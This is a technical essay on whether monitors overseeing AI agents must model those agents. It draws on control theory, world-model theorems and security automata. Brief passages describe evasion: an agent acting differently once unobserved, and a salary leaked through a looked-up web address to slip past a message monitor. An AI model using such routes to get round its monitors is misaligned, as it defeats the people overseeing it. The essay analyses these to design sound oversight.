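If a model is any function from states to responses, the claim that every reliable overseer contains a model of its agent is true except for overseers that randomize needlessly, but it is trivial because even an overseer that stops everything has such a model. The same is true if a model is any set of beliefs that an observer can attribute to the overseer. Defining a model as algorithmic information shared with the agent is hardly better. Most overseers share a few bits with their agents, such as the format of a command, and if many bits are required, the overseer that stops everything is a counterexample. Requiring a faithful copy of the agent's dynamics would make the claim substantial, but Wonham's proof of that version depends on conditions that ordinary monitors violate.

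The claim that a reliable overseer must contain a model is interesting if "model" means a predictor of the agent's behaviour that the overseer itself uses, because the claim could then be false and, if true, would rule out some designs. People could also test it on a given overseer by scrambling the predictor's forecasts and checking whether the overseer misses more harmful actions. Neither the good regulator theorem nor the internal model principle proves this version of the claim for overseers in general. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem comes closest, but the summary it requires may describe backups rather than the agent.

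## Regulators that work without a model

The internal model principle applies only to controllers that meet all its conditions. Engineers have built many regulators that drop one of these conditions and work well without a model of anything outside themselves. The most famous of these regulators does not meet the requirement of zero error.

### Watt's governor

A steam engine has to turn its flywheel at a steady speed while the load on it changes. James Watt kept the speed steady with a device already common in windmills. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

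Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give the standard equations, which in slightly simplified notation are

ψ̈ = n²ω² sin ψ cos ψ − (g/l) sin ψ − r·ψ̇

I·ω̇ = M cos ψ − G

Here ψ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the flywheel and G is the torque of the load. The constants are the gear ratio n, gravity g, the arm length l, the friction r, the flywheel's inertia I and the engine's torque M with the valve fully open. At a steady speed all the rates of change are zero, so cos ψ = G/M and n²ω² = g/(l cos ψ). Together these give

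ω² = gM/(n²·l·G)

The steady speed therefore falls as the load rises. An engine that runs at 100 revolutions per minute slows to 95.3 when the load grows by 10%, and it stays there until the load changes again. In these equations, the same extra load would slow an engine with a fixed valve until it stopped, so the governor greatly reduces the error but never removes it.

The internal model principle predicts this error. A constant load is a constant disturbance, and removing its effect completely requires an integrator, which the governor lacks. In steady state, each valve opening corresponds to one arm angle, and each arm angle to one speed. A heavier load needs a wider valve opening, so the arms must sit lower and the engine must run more slowly.

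Maxwell had already drawn this distinction in *On Governors* (1868). He called devices like Watt's "moderators", and for a simple one he calculated a final speed of V + (P − R)/F, where V is the normal speed, P the driving power, R the resistance and F the strength of the correction. In what he considered a true governor, the speed error moves a separate piece, and the distance it has travelled sets how tight the brake is, so the piece can come to rest only at the normal speed. This is integral action, a century before Francis and Wonham. Maxwell also described its main danger. When the engineer Fleeming Jenkin's governor was set to correct faster and faster, it eventually broke into "a dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked.

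### Whether the governor represents anything

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that thinking may not need representations, meaning internal states that stand in for something else. He contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one that measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates a new valve setting, applies it and starts again.

Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), answers van Gelder's four reasons for denying that the arm angle represents the engine's speed. The first is that people explain the governor without ever mentioning representations. Bechtel replies that they still describe one, because a flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, and Watt added the arms to turn speed into something the linkage could use. Van Gelder's second reason is that a correlation between angle and speed would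 not be enough for representation, and his third is that even the correlation fails, since the arms lag behind the engine except at equilibrium. Bechtel replies that the angle is a representation because the valve uses it, and that the lag only makes the representation slightly wrong. Van Gelder's last and deepest reason is that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relation too complex for one to stand in for the other. Bechtel replies that a thing can stand in for something it also influences.

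Bechtel's replies are convincing, but they show only that the angle of the governor's arms indicates the engine's present speed, as a thermostat's thermometer indicates the present temperature. The angle does not predict future speed. At equilibrium it also indicates the load, through cos ψ = G/M, which makes the governor a model of its load under Conant and Ashby's definition. But the angle can indicate a new load only because that load has already changed the speed.

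Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg go further and derive the engine's equation from active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as ways to reduce prediction error. On this reading, the governor acts as if it expects its arms to be at their resting angle and works the valve to make that true. They offer this as an observer's "as-if" description and warn that virtually any system can be described this way, so it may explain little. Virgo and colleagues take a similar view of the many simulated organisms that perform tasks with no apparent model, because under their theorem the model an observer attributes to an organism can be trivial.

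### Keeping the error within a chosen margin

The governor's error depends on the load. *Funnel control* lets the designer choose the largest acceptable error in advance. The designer sets a band around the target, which may narrow over time like a funnel, and the controller pushes harder as the error approaches the edge. In the simplest law that Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, describe, the control is

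u = −k·e, with k = φ/(1 − φ²e²)

where e is the error and φ is 1 divided by the funnel's half-width. The gain k grows without limit near the edge, so the error never gets there.

In this example, the room from the linear theorem, ẋ = −x + b·u + d, has b = 1 and a permitted error of 0.5 degrees, so φ = 2. The room settles as follows.

| Disturbance d | Steady error | Gain k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 2.8 |
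| 10 | 0.47 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.4975 | 200 |

If the control is only half as strong as expected, the first error becomes 0.34, which is still inside the funnel. The controller stores neither b nor any rule for how d changes. The disturbance can be a constant, a sine wave or any other bounded signal.

The designer does have to know some general facts about the plant. In the room, b must be positive. In larger plants, the designer also needs the *relative degree*, the number of times one has to differentiate the output before the control appears in it. Any behaviour of such a plant that doesn't show in the output must also be stable on its own. Given these facts, one fixed controller works for every plant in the class, including some that obey partial differential equations.

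The method also assumes that the equipment can supply whatever input the control law computes. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) notes that the control stays bounded, but the bound can't be calculated in advance without knowing the system. In the room, a cooler with a maximum output of 5 would be enough for d = 1 and far too weak for d = 10. According to *Robust Funnel Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2023), funnel controllers can't plan ahead because they have no model, and this often leads to high control values with sudden peaks.

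None of this contradicts the internal model principle, because the error does not go to zero. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan explain that earlier adaptive controllers aimed at zero error, so they had to contain a component that could generate the reference signal. Accepting a margin of error made that component unnecessary and the controllers much simpler.

Under plain funnel control, the error often stays close to the funnel's edge, where the high gain makes the controller very sensitive to measurement noise. *Asymptotic tracking by funnel control with internal models* (Berger, Hackl and Trenn, 2023) adds back an internal model of the reference and proves that, for a class of linear plants, the error then goes to zero if one gain is large enough. The controller still doesn't need the plant's parameters. Narrowing the funnel to zero width would also force the error to zero, but in the room with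 d = 1 the control has to stay near −1 as the error vanishes, so the gain would have to grow without bound.

### Zero error by switching

*Sliding-mode control* reaches exactly zero error without an internal model and with a finite control. It gives up smoothness instead. Consider

ẋ = u + d, u = −2 sign(x)

where sign(x) is 1 if x is positive and −1 if x is negative. The disturbance d can change in any way between −1 and 1, and the controller never learns its value. From x = 3, the rate ẋ is always between −3 and −1, so x reaches zero after at least one second and at most three. It then stays there, because x falls at a rate of at least 1 whenever it is above zero and rises at least that fast whenever it is below.

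A continuous function of x could not do this, because it has only one value at x = 0, while the control that holds x at zero is −d, which varies. At x = 0, the switching controller jumps between −2 and 2 so fast that only its average matters, and that average always settles at −d. If d is 0.5, the control spends 62.5% of the time at −2 and 37.5% at 2, which averages −0.5. Engineers call this average the *equivalent control*.

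Real switches take time to act. With a delay of 0.01 seconds, x can overshoot by up to 0.03 and will rattle around zero. This *chattering* wears out valves and motors, so designers often replace the jump with a steep slope, which turns the controller into an ordinary high-gain controller. In this example, using u = −200x whenever x is within 0.01 of zero stops the rattling but leaves an error of 0.0025 when d is 0.5.

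The average of the control signal measures the present disturbance, d, but is not a model of it. Engineers can read off d by smoothing the signal, and some measure disturbances this way. However, the controller has no memory and doesn't use the average, which doesn't indicate what d will be a second later. The measurement also exists only while the loop is closed. If the controller were cut off from x, the control would stick at −2 or 2, whereas an integrator cut off in the same way would keep holding the constant it had reached.

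The designer still had to know that d stays between -2 and 2. If d rose to 3 and stayed there, x would climb without limit.

### Controlling a plant the designer barely knows

Even a simple controller usually depends on somebody's knowledge of the plant. If ẋ = a·x + b·u and a is positive, x runs away when left alone. For positive b, the control u = −k·x prevents this only if k is greater than a/b. Some adaptive controllers estimate a and b as they run and choose k from the estimates, so they do build a model of the plant. A *universal adaptive stabiliser* makes no estimates. It raises the gain for as long as there is any error:

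u = −k·x, k̇ = x²

The proof that this works is short. The rate of change of x² is 2x·ẋ, which equals 2(a − b·k)·x², or 2(a − b·k)·k̇. If x starts at x₀ and k at 0, adding up these changes gives

x² = x₀² + 2a·k − b·k²

The right-hand side would be negative for large k, but the left-hand side is a square and cannot be negative, so k stays bounded. Since k accumulates x², it can stay bounded only if x goes to zero.

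With a, b and x₀ all equal to 1, x first climbs to 1.41 and then goes to zero, and the gain ends at 2.41. With a = 10 instead, x climbs to about 10 before it falls. The final gain depends on the starting point as well as the plant, so it is not a hidden estimate of the plant. With a = 1 and x₀ = 3, it ends at 4.16, although the plant is the same as in the first case.

This law requires b to be positive. In 1983 the control theorist Stephen Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every such plant if the sign of b was unknown, and the mathematician Roger Nussbaum disproved the conjecture in the same year. One controller of Nussbaum's type is

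u = k² cos(k)·x, k̇ = x²

As k grows, the factor k² cos k alternates between increasingly large positive and negative values, so the controller in effect pushes in one direction and then the other, with increasing force, until one works.

The trials can drive x far from zero. For a = 10, b = −1 and x₀ = 1, with k starting at 0, x rises to 11.8, falls to 6.1, rises again to 21.4 and then goes to zero. A controller designed with known a and b could have brought x down from 1 without any rise.

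These plants have a single state. Bengt Mårtensson proved in 1985 that for linear plants with many states, inputs and outputs, the designer needs to know only the order (number of internal states) of some regulator that would stabilise the plant. The designer doesn't have to know which regulator that is.

Outside disturbances cause another problem, which Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan illustrate with the plant ẋ = u + d and the first of these two laws. As d gradually approaches 3, the error x equals (1 + t)^(−1/3) and the gain equals 3(1 + t)^(1/3) − 3. After 1,000 seconds the error is about 0.1 and the gain 27, and after a million seconds they are about 0.01 and 297. The error goes to zero without an integrator, but only because the gain grows forever, which no real equipment could sustain. The remedy is to stop raising the gain while the error is within a chosen margin. The gain then settles,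 but this guarantees only that the error approaches the margin.

A universal stabiliser finds out what works by letting the error grow, which is tolerable only if the plant can recover.

### A bacterium with an integrator

Some regulators that seem to have no model turn out to contain one. An example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in straight runs interrupted by random turns. Its receptor activity determines how often it turns. After a change in chemical concentration, this activity returns exactly to its usual level, even though the amounts of the proteins involved vary widely between cells. Yi and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, traced the exact return to integral feedback.

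A small model in Sontag (2002), *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, shows why the total number of receptors acts as an integrator. Let x₁ be the concentration of free receptors, x₂ that of receptors bound to the chemical, and u the concentration of the chemical itself. Then

ẋ₁ = a₁ − a₂x₁ + a₃x₂ − a₄x₁u

ẋ₂ = a₅ − a₆x₂ + a₄x₁u

with positive constants a₁ to a₆. Adding the equations cancels the terms that contain u. The total, B = x₁ + x₂, therefore changes at the rate

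Ḃ = (a₁ + a₅) − [a₂x₁ + (a₆ − a₃)x₂]

The square bracket equals the receptors' activity up to a constant factor, and a₁ + a₅ is its normal level, so B accumulates the error.

For example, let a₂ and a₆ be 2 and the other constants 1, so that the activity is 2x₁ + x₂ and its normal level is 2. When u is 1, x₁ settles at 0.6 and x₂ at 0.8. When u is 11, they settle at 0.2 and 1.6. The activity is 2 in both cases, while the total rises from 1.4 to 1.8 to compensate for the higher concentration.

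Neither kind of receptor is an integrator by itself, so someone examining the parts one at a time could easily miss the integrator. Sontag suggests that the internal model principle could help biologists choose between mathematical models of a cell, because only some candidates contain the required subsystem.

A steadily rising concentration still leaves a lasting error, as it would with any single integrator. This error helps the bacterium by making it turn less often while it swims towards food.

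### The information a regulator needs

Regulators without a model still depend on readings, except in special cases such as a stop button. The *data-rate theorem* gives the minimum rate of information flow that can keep an unstable system under control. Several groups of control theorists proved general forms of it in the early 2000s.

Suppose x′ = 3x + u, where x′ is the next state and u is the control, and x starts between −1 and 1. With one bit per step, the regulator can learn which half of the possible range x is in. That halves the range, but the plant then triples it, so its width grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, from 2 to about 115 after ten steps. With two bits per step, the regulator can learn which quarter x is in, so the width is multiplied by 0.75 per step and falls to about 0.11 after ten. No controller could stop the growth with one bit per step, because u shifts the range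 without narrowing it.

Keeping a plant x′ = a·x + u bounded when |a| is above 1 takes more than log₂|a| bits per step on average, which is about 1.58 here. For a linear plant with several states, the minimum is the sum of log₂|λ| over all eigenvalues λ with magnitude above 1. A stable plant needs no information to stay bounded.

The theorem does not require the regulator to contain a model, although a model can reduce the data it needs. The regulator in the example can work with two bits per step only if it tracks how the plant shifts and stretches the range. A regulator that receives x to many decimal places can apply u = −3x and needs no memory.

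Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound on how much a regulator can gain from information in a single step. Let X be the state before the regulator acts, X′ the state afterwards and C the regulator's action. Then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

The left side is the reduction in entropy. The term ΔH_open is the largest reduction any fixed action can achieve from any starting distribution, and I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X | C) is the information the action carries about the state. The proof conditions on the action. Each fixed action can reduce the entropy by at most ΔH_open, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − ΔH_open. Replacing H(X | C) with H(X) − I(X; C) gives the bound.

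Suppose a system is equally likely to be in any of eight positions on a circle, and the regulator can only rotate it. A fixed rotation leaves all eight positions equally likely, so ΔH_open is zero, as it is for every other starting distribution. If the regulator can detect which half of the circle the system is in, it can rotate one half onto the other. This leaves four possible positions, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. If the regulator also has a reset that sends every position to the same place, ΔH_open is 3 bits and the regulator needs no information, as with an overseer that simply halts its agent.

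Under the bound, a bit of information counts the same whatever its source. A bit from a forecast of an agent's next command can reduce the uncertainty by no more than a bit from reading the command itself, so the bound provides no reason for an overseer to forecast unless the reading would be missing, unreliable or too late.

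## Theorems that capable agents must have world models

Each regulator in the last section had one task, such as holding a speed or a temperature steady. An agent that handles many tasks may need to know more. Since 2024, several theorems have shown that an agent that succeeds across a wide enough range of tasks must encode facts about its environment, whatever its design and training.

### Adapting to changes in the environment

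*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The environment is a set of variables, some of which cause others. A *causal model* is a diagram of which variables directly cause which, plus the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. It predicts what happens when someone changes a variable from outside, which correlations alone cannot do.

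The changes in the theorem are *local interventions*. Each one alters a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, for instance by fixing its value, adding a constant to it, or turning every yes into a no. Interventions can form a mixture, in which each happens with some probability. The agent knows which mixture applies and has to decide well without retraining.

Richens and Everitt prove that the agent's best decisions under all such mixtures determine the full causal model of the variables that influence the utility, including those the agent never observes. If the decisions fall short of the best by a regret of δ, they determine an approximate model. Its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may omit weak causal links.

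A small example shows how decisions can reveal causes. Suppose an agent has to guess whether last night's backup failed, and a full disk makes it fail with probability p. We tell the agent that, with probability q, somebody filled the disk, and that otherwise they made sure the backup succeeded. The chance of failure is then qp, so the best guess switches from "succeeded" to "failed" when qp passes 1/2. An agent that switches at q = 0.625 has revealed that p is 0.8. Repeating the procedure with an emptied disk gives the chance of failure in that case, and if the two chances differ, the disk affects the backup.

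The theorem has three main conditions. The best decision must depend on how likely the environment's states are. Every variable must be able to affect the expected utility, which holds except in rare, finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes only the spread of another variable. The agent's decision must not influence the environment, which is true of a diagnosis but not of most actions. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a follow-up cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), addresses decisions that do influence the environment.

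### Pursuing many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal. Let P be the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. A world model is a set of estimates of these transition probabilities. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions.
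- The agent observes the state completely.
- The transition probabilities never change.
- Some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other.
- The agent's *policy*, the rule that gives its next action for each history and goal, involves no randomness.

The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action in one of them. Each goal must be met now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such goals has *depth* n. A composite goal joins sequences with "or", and its depth is that of the longest sequence. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a repair of several steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

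The agent has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every composite goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 the bound takes these values:

| Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest error |
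|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 442 | 0.11 |

At depth 5 the policy reveals little about P, since an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with almost any value from low to high. At depth 50 it gives a fair approximation. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode an equally good approximation if it maintains that rate up to depth 442.

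### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof uses a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways. Suppose we want to find the probability p that action a in state s leads to s′. Under the first option, the agent starts with one specified action, then tries a in s ten times and has to reach s′ at most k times. Under the second, it starts with a different action, makes the same ten attempts and has to reach s′ more than k times. Its first action shows which option it has chosen.

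If p is 0.3, the best achievable chances are as follows.

| k | At most k times | More than k times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

An optimal agent chooses "more than k" for k = 1 and k = 2, and "at most k" from k = 3 onwards. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives the estimate 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 may take the worse option if it is at least 60% as good as the better one. At k = 2 the worse option is 62% as good, so this agent might switch there, which would give an estimate of 0.2.

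Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt requires getting to s, taking the action and then seeing the right outcome. More attempts locate p more precisely, so the error bound shrinks as the depth grows. The proof requires every state to be reachable from every other so that the agent can always get back to s for another attempt. The chances in the table therefore depend on p alone.

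Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience, and then estimated all the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average errors included these:

| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
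|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

However much they were trained, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The estimates were still good when the agents did well on average. But these agents had learned an explicit model of the environment and used it to plan. The extraction method had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that an agent's choices can reveal a model it has, but it does not test whether an agent without one could do as well.

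### Goals that end at the next step

The error bound is useless for goals of depth 1, and a second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that no better proof could give a useful bound for purely immediate goals. To be optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states after the next step", an agent only has to know which action is most likely to get there. It makes the same choice whether two actions have chances of 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.51 and 0.50. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so any set of choices is compatible with any value of P. Studying such an agent therefore can't put limits on even one transition probability.

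The agent's choices can still carry some information, because choosing one action over another shows that the chosen action is at least as likely to reach the target. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much a policy that is optimal for just one reward reveals about its environment. They assume that the policy fixes one action for each state, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the observer initially considers every possible table of transition probabilities equally likely.

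With 20 states and 5 actions there are 5²⁰ such policies. Relabelling the actions turns any environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Ties have probability zero. Learning which policy is best therefore provides log₂ 5²⁰, or about 46, bits. This is true even if only the next step's reward counts, as long as the agent might start in any state. But 46 bits is very little compared with a full world model, which would have to specify 1,900 independent probabilities.

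Predicting the next state may not improve a one-step choice. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that a decision based on a world model's prediction can be no better than the best decision based on the model's inputs, because the prediction adds no evidence. The result compares decision rules that have the same information, but a neural network of limited size might still decide better if it makes a prediction first.

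### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two options of an either-or goal would get at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

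Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Suppose p is 0.3 again. An optimal agent would rather aim for three failures in a row (probability 0.343) than one success (0.3), but would rather aim for one success than four failures in a row (0.24). These two choices imply that p is between 0.276 and 0.318. With goals of this kind, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

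The extension also covers agents that see only part of the state, but only if the goals refer to the hidden states. An agent can then achieve a goal without noticing. For the goals in the proof, it can move at random after its first action, because there is no deadline and the required attempts eventually happen. It only has to know which option is more likely to succeed. If the goals refer to observations instead, the result fails. Cifuentes gives the example of an agent that sees the same thing in every state. Such an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden states.

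Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over the test goals and treats each goal as a bet. Suppose the better option succeeds with probability 1/2 + m and the worse one with probability 1/2 − m. If the agent picks the worse option with probability w, its regret as a share of the best success rate is

w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

For m = 0.3 this is 0.75w, so an agent with a regret of 0.03 makes the wrong bet only 4% of the time. When m is close to zero, a wrong bet adds almost no regret, so we can infer little from regret about how the agent bets in these cases. Nayebi shows that in a fully observed environment, low average regret on these bets is enough to recover the transition probabilities with a small average error. Nayebi also cites Khetarpal and colleagues' *Affordances enable partial world modeling with LLMs* (2026) as another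 extension for fully observed environments.

When the agent doesn't see the full state, Nayebi's bets are about future observations, such as whether a certain series of actions will produce an error message. An agent with low average regret has to pick the likelier side of most bets whose odds are not close to even. Even perfect bets don't reveal the probabilities, since the agent should bet on an event whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. We can estimate the probabilities if the agent also has to choose between the event and lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error of the recovered probabilities is at most 0.05.

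Another of Nayebi's theorems concerns memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has an 80% chance after one and a 20% chance after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way, and its average regret over the pair is 0.375. To have low regret, the agent's memory must therefore differ between the two histories. Like Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, this theorem is about what an agent stores, but it doesn't require optimal decisions or minimal storage.

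Even perfect transition probabilities don't always determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In one of Nayebi's examples, a coin toss alone decides the next state. In a variant, the toss decides whether the next state matches the agent's action. Each next state has a probability of 1/2 under either action in both examples. But with the same toss, the other action would have led to the same state in the first example and the opposite state in the second. Someone investigating an incident may therefore be unable to tell from a world model of this kind whether a different response would have prevented it.

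### Encoding a model and using one

All these proofs show that an outsider could calculate facts about the environment from the agent's choices, but not that the agent does so. Richens and colleagues say their own theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem. It would contain no forecasts, so it would not count as a usable predictor.

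Even so, the result is much stronger than the good regulator theorem. An agent that always takes the same action can count as a model under the 1970 definition, but it could not have a low failure rate on these goals. And while an observer can attribute beliefs to an object as simple as a doorstop, the probabilities recovered from a capable agent must match the real environment.

Harwood and colleagues object that the goals in the 2025 theorem feel unnatural, and that achieving them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. The criticism is fair, because an agent that can always tell whether "at most three times in ten" is a better aim than "more than three times in ten" is already close to knowing the probability. A useful agent might do everything its users want and still be bad at such counting tasks. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple goals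 would also work. Cifuentes' shorter goals support this expectation, though they also involve counting. Nayebi accepts that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states if its goals never test the difference.

### An overseer in the agent's place

These theorems are about agents that pursue goals, and an overseer can be treated as such an agent. Its actions are to pass, block or replace a command, and its environment includes the AI agent it watches as well as the files and accounts. The environment's transition probabilities partly describe what the AI agent is likely to do next. An overseer that met the conditions of the 2025 theorem would therefore have to encode a model of the AI agent's behaviour, at least in the sense that an outsider could extract one.

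An overseer that approves single steps is closer to the agent with immediate goals. For each command, it has to know which response is most likely to lead to an acceptable next state, but it can always get this right without encoding any particular transition probability. For an overseer with two responses, Harwood and colleagues' formula gives one bit per state, matching the one bit per command required by the law of requisite variety. Even that figure depends on the observer not knowing in advance what each response does. An observer who already knows that stopping is always best learns nothing from an overseer that always stops.

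An overseer that looks only one step ahead may still need a model, because the stakes can vary. In the earlier deletion example, if an overseer decides correctly for every possible level of harm, its decisions reveal the exact probability of a backup, as the lotteries do in Nayebi's theorem.

The 2025 theorem suggests, however, that an overseer must encode a detailed world model if it can reliably steer towards a wide enough range of distant goals. An overseer would need this ability if it had to take over whenever the AI agent failed and complete whatever project the users named, through long sequences of commands. Few overseers have such a broad job, since most only have to prevent a short list of harms and leave the projects to the AI agent.

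The 2025 theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other. This excludes irreversible harm, which overseers most need to prevent. Once an AI agent has deleted the only copy of the customer records, for example, no action can restore them. A goal such as "lose the records three times in ten attempts" is then impossible, and every overseer meets the theorem's standard for it because the best achievable success rate is zero.

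Some either-or goals would still be possible, such as "lose the records at the first attempt, or make ten attempts without losing them". But the overseer's choice would reveal the probability of loss only if the overseer were good at destroying records on request. The goal people actually give it is to keep the records, and the best policy for that goal is to block the deletion whether the chance of loss is 1% or 99%.

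Serious harm is also often rare, and the theorem requires little knowledge of rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, a depth of 50 and a failure rate of 0.1, the permitted error is 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability, so the theorem doesn't require the overseer to distinguish this transition from an impossible one.

Nayebi's theorems about bets on observations do not need the reachability assumption, and one of the paper's examples has states that the system never leaves. The theorems would apply to a monitor that has to forecast an AI agent's behaviour, including irreversible acts. If the agent behaves differently once it has learned that nobody is checking, and this changes which forecasts are right, a monitor with low regret has to remember whether the agent has learned it. The monitor has to track this fact about the agent because its task is to forecast the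 agent's behaviour, and many monitors have an easier task.

The 2024 theorem can apply to monitors that only give verdicts, provided the verdicts do not influence the AI agent. If such a monitor must stay accurate under every local change in the factors that make a command harmful, including the agent's habits, it would need a causal model that covers those habits. But the theorem requires the best decision to depend on how likely the environment's states are, which isn't true for some monitors. For example, if the rule is that no payment may exceed a limit, the verdict depends only on the amount, so a monitor that reads the amount correctly will stay accurate however the agent changes.

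## Monitors that stop an agent without knowing how it works

The monitor that checks payments against a limit has no information about how the agent works. Computer security has a theory of which rules such a monitor can enforce by watching an agent's steps and intervening. In the theory, an agent is any program that takes one step after another.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that see each step just before the program takes it and can halt the program. Firewalls and operating-system access controls work this way. Such a monitor has only the record of steps so far. It can't analyse the code, predict later steps or find out what the program would have done with other inputs.

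Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules whose every violation happens at a definite step and can't be repaired afterwards. The argument is short:

1. The monitor sees one run at a time, so the rule must judge each run on its own.
2. The program might stop for good at any moment. Whatever record the monitor has allowed so far must therefore already obey the rule, and it can't count on later steps to put things right.
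3. The monitor has to reject a forbidden run after finitely many steps, or it would never act.

"No payment exceeds $1,000" is a safety property, but "every customer eventually gets an answer" is not, because the answer could still come however long a customer has waited. "Nobody can infer salaries from the agent's messages" is not a safety property either, because whether a message reveals a salary depends on what the agent would have written if the salary had been different, which is a fact about other runs.

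### A monitor with two states

Schneider describes such monitors as *security automata*. A security automaton has a set of states, one or more starting states, a set of input symbols that stand for the program's steps, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and symbol. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the automaton has a move for it. If it does, the program takes the step and the automaton changes state; otherwise, the monitor halts the program. When several moves are possible, the automaton tracks every state it could be in, and the monitor halts the program only when none of those states has a move for the next step.

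Schneider's first example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. If the rule applies only to secret files, the automaton looks like this.

| State | Agent reads a secret file | Agent sends a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not read (start) | Go to "read" | Stay | Stay |
| Read | Stay | No move | Stay |

Suppose an agent is preparing a report on staff costs.

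| Step | What the agent attempts | State before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send "starting now" to the manager | Not read | Allowed |
| 2 | Read the public calendar | Not read | Allowed |
| 3 | Read the secret salary file | Not read | Allowed, state becomes "read" |
| 4 | Calculate an average | Read | Allowed |
| 5 | Send "report finished" to the manager | Read | Agent halted |

The monitor halted the agent even though the last message contained no salaries. Checking the message's text would not show whether it leaked anything, since "finished" could be a code word for a high average. People want to prevent a flow of information, but no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that. Schneider points out that mechanisms said to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule instead, so they also stop harmless runs.

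### Why the monitor needs no model of the agent

The two-state automaton records only whether the agent has read a secret file. It contains nothing about how the agent chooses its steps, yet its guarantee covers every possible agent. An agent breaks the rule only if it sends a message after reading a secret file. Reading the file puts the automaton permanently in the state "read", which has no transition for sending, so the monitor stops the agent if it tries to send. This argument doesn't depend on the agent's code, so the guarantee still holds for a new version of the agent, and even for one that has studied the monitor.

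Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends the theory to language-model agents that send emails and move money, and it too requires a monitor to work for every sequence of actions an agent might propose. One of Ray's examples is a daily cap on the total an assistant may transfer to any one recipient. The monitor keeps a running total for each recipient, so the agent can't get past the cap by splitting a large transfer into forty small ones. The monitor in *VIGIL* (2026), which checks the tool calls of language-model agents, belongs to the same tradition.

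A measured error rate is much more fragile than a guarantee that holds for every stream of actions. Ray shows that when blocking changes what an agent proposes next, logs from an agent that was never blocked may not be enough to estimate how often the monitor will fail in use. The guarantee still holds in that case because it covers whatever the agent proposes.

Monitors of this kind are also easy to combine. Schneider notes that several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules. People can therefore write and inspect each rule separately.

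### What the monitor needs instead

The rule has to be right, including its definition of each step. According to Schneider, there may be many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and the rule's author has to find them all. For example, an agent with access to a command line could send out a salary by putting it into a web address and then looking the address up. Finding such routes can take detailed knowledge of what the agent can do, though not of how it decides.

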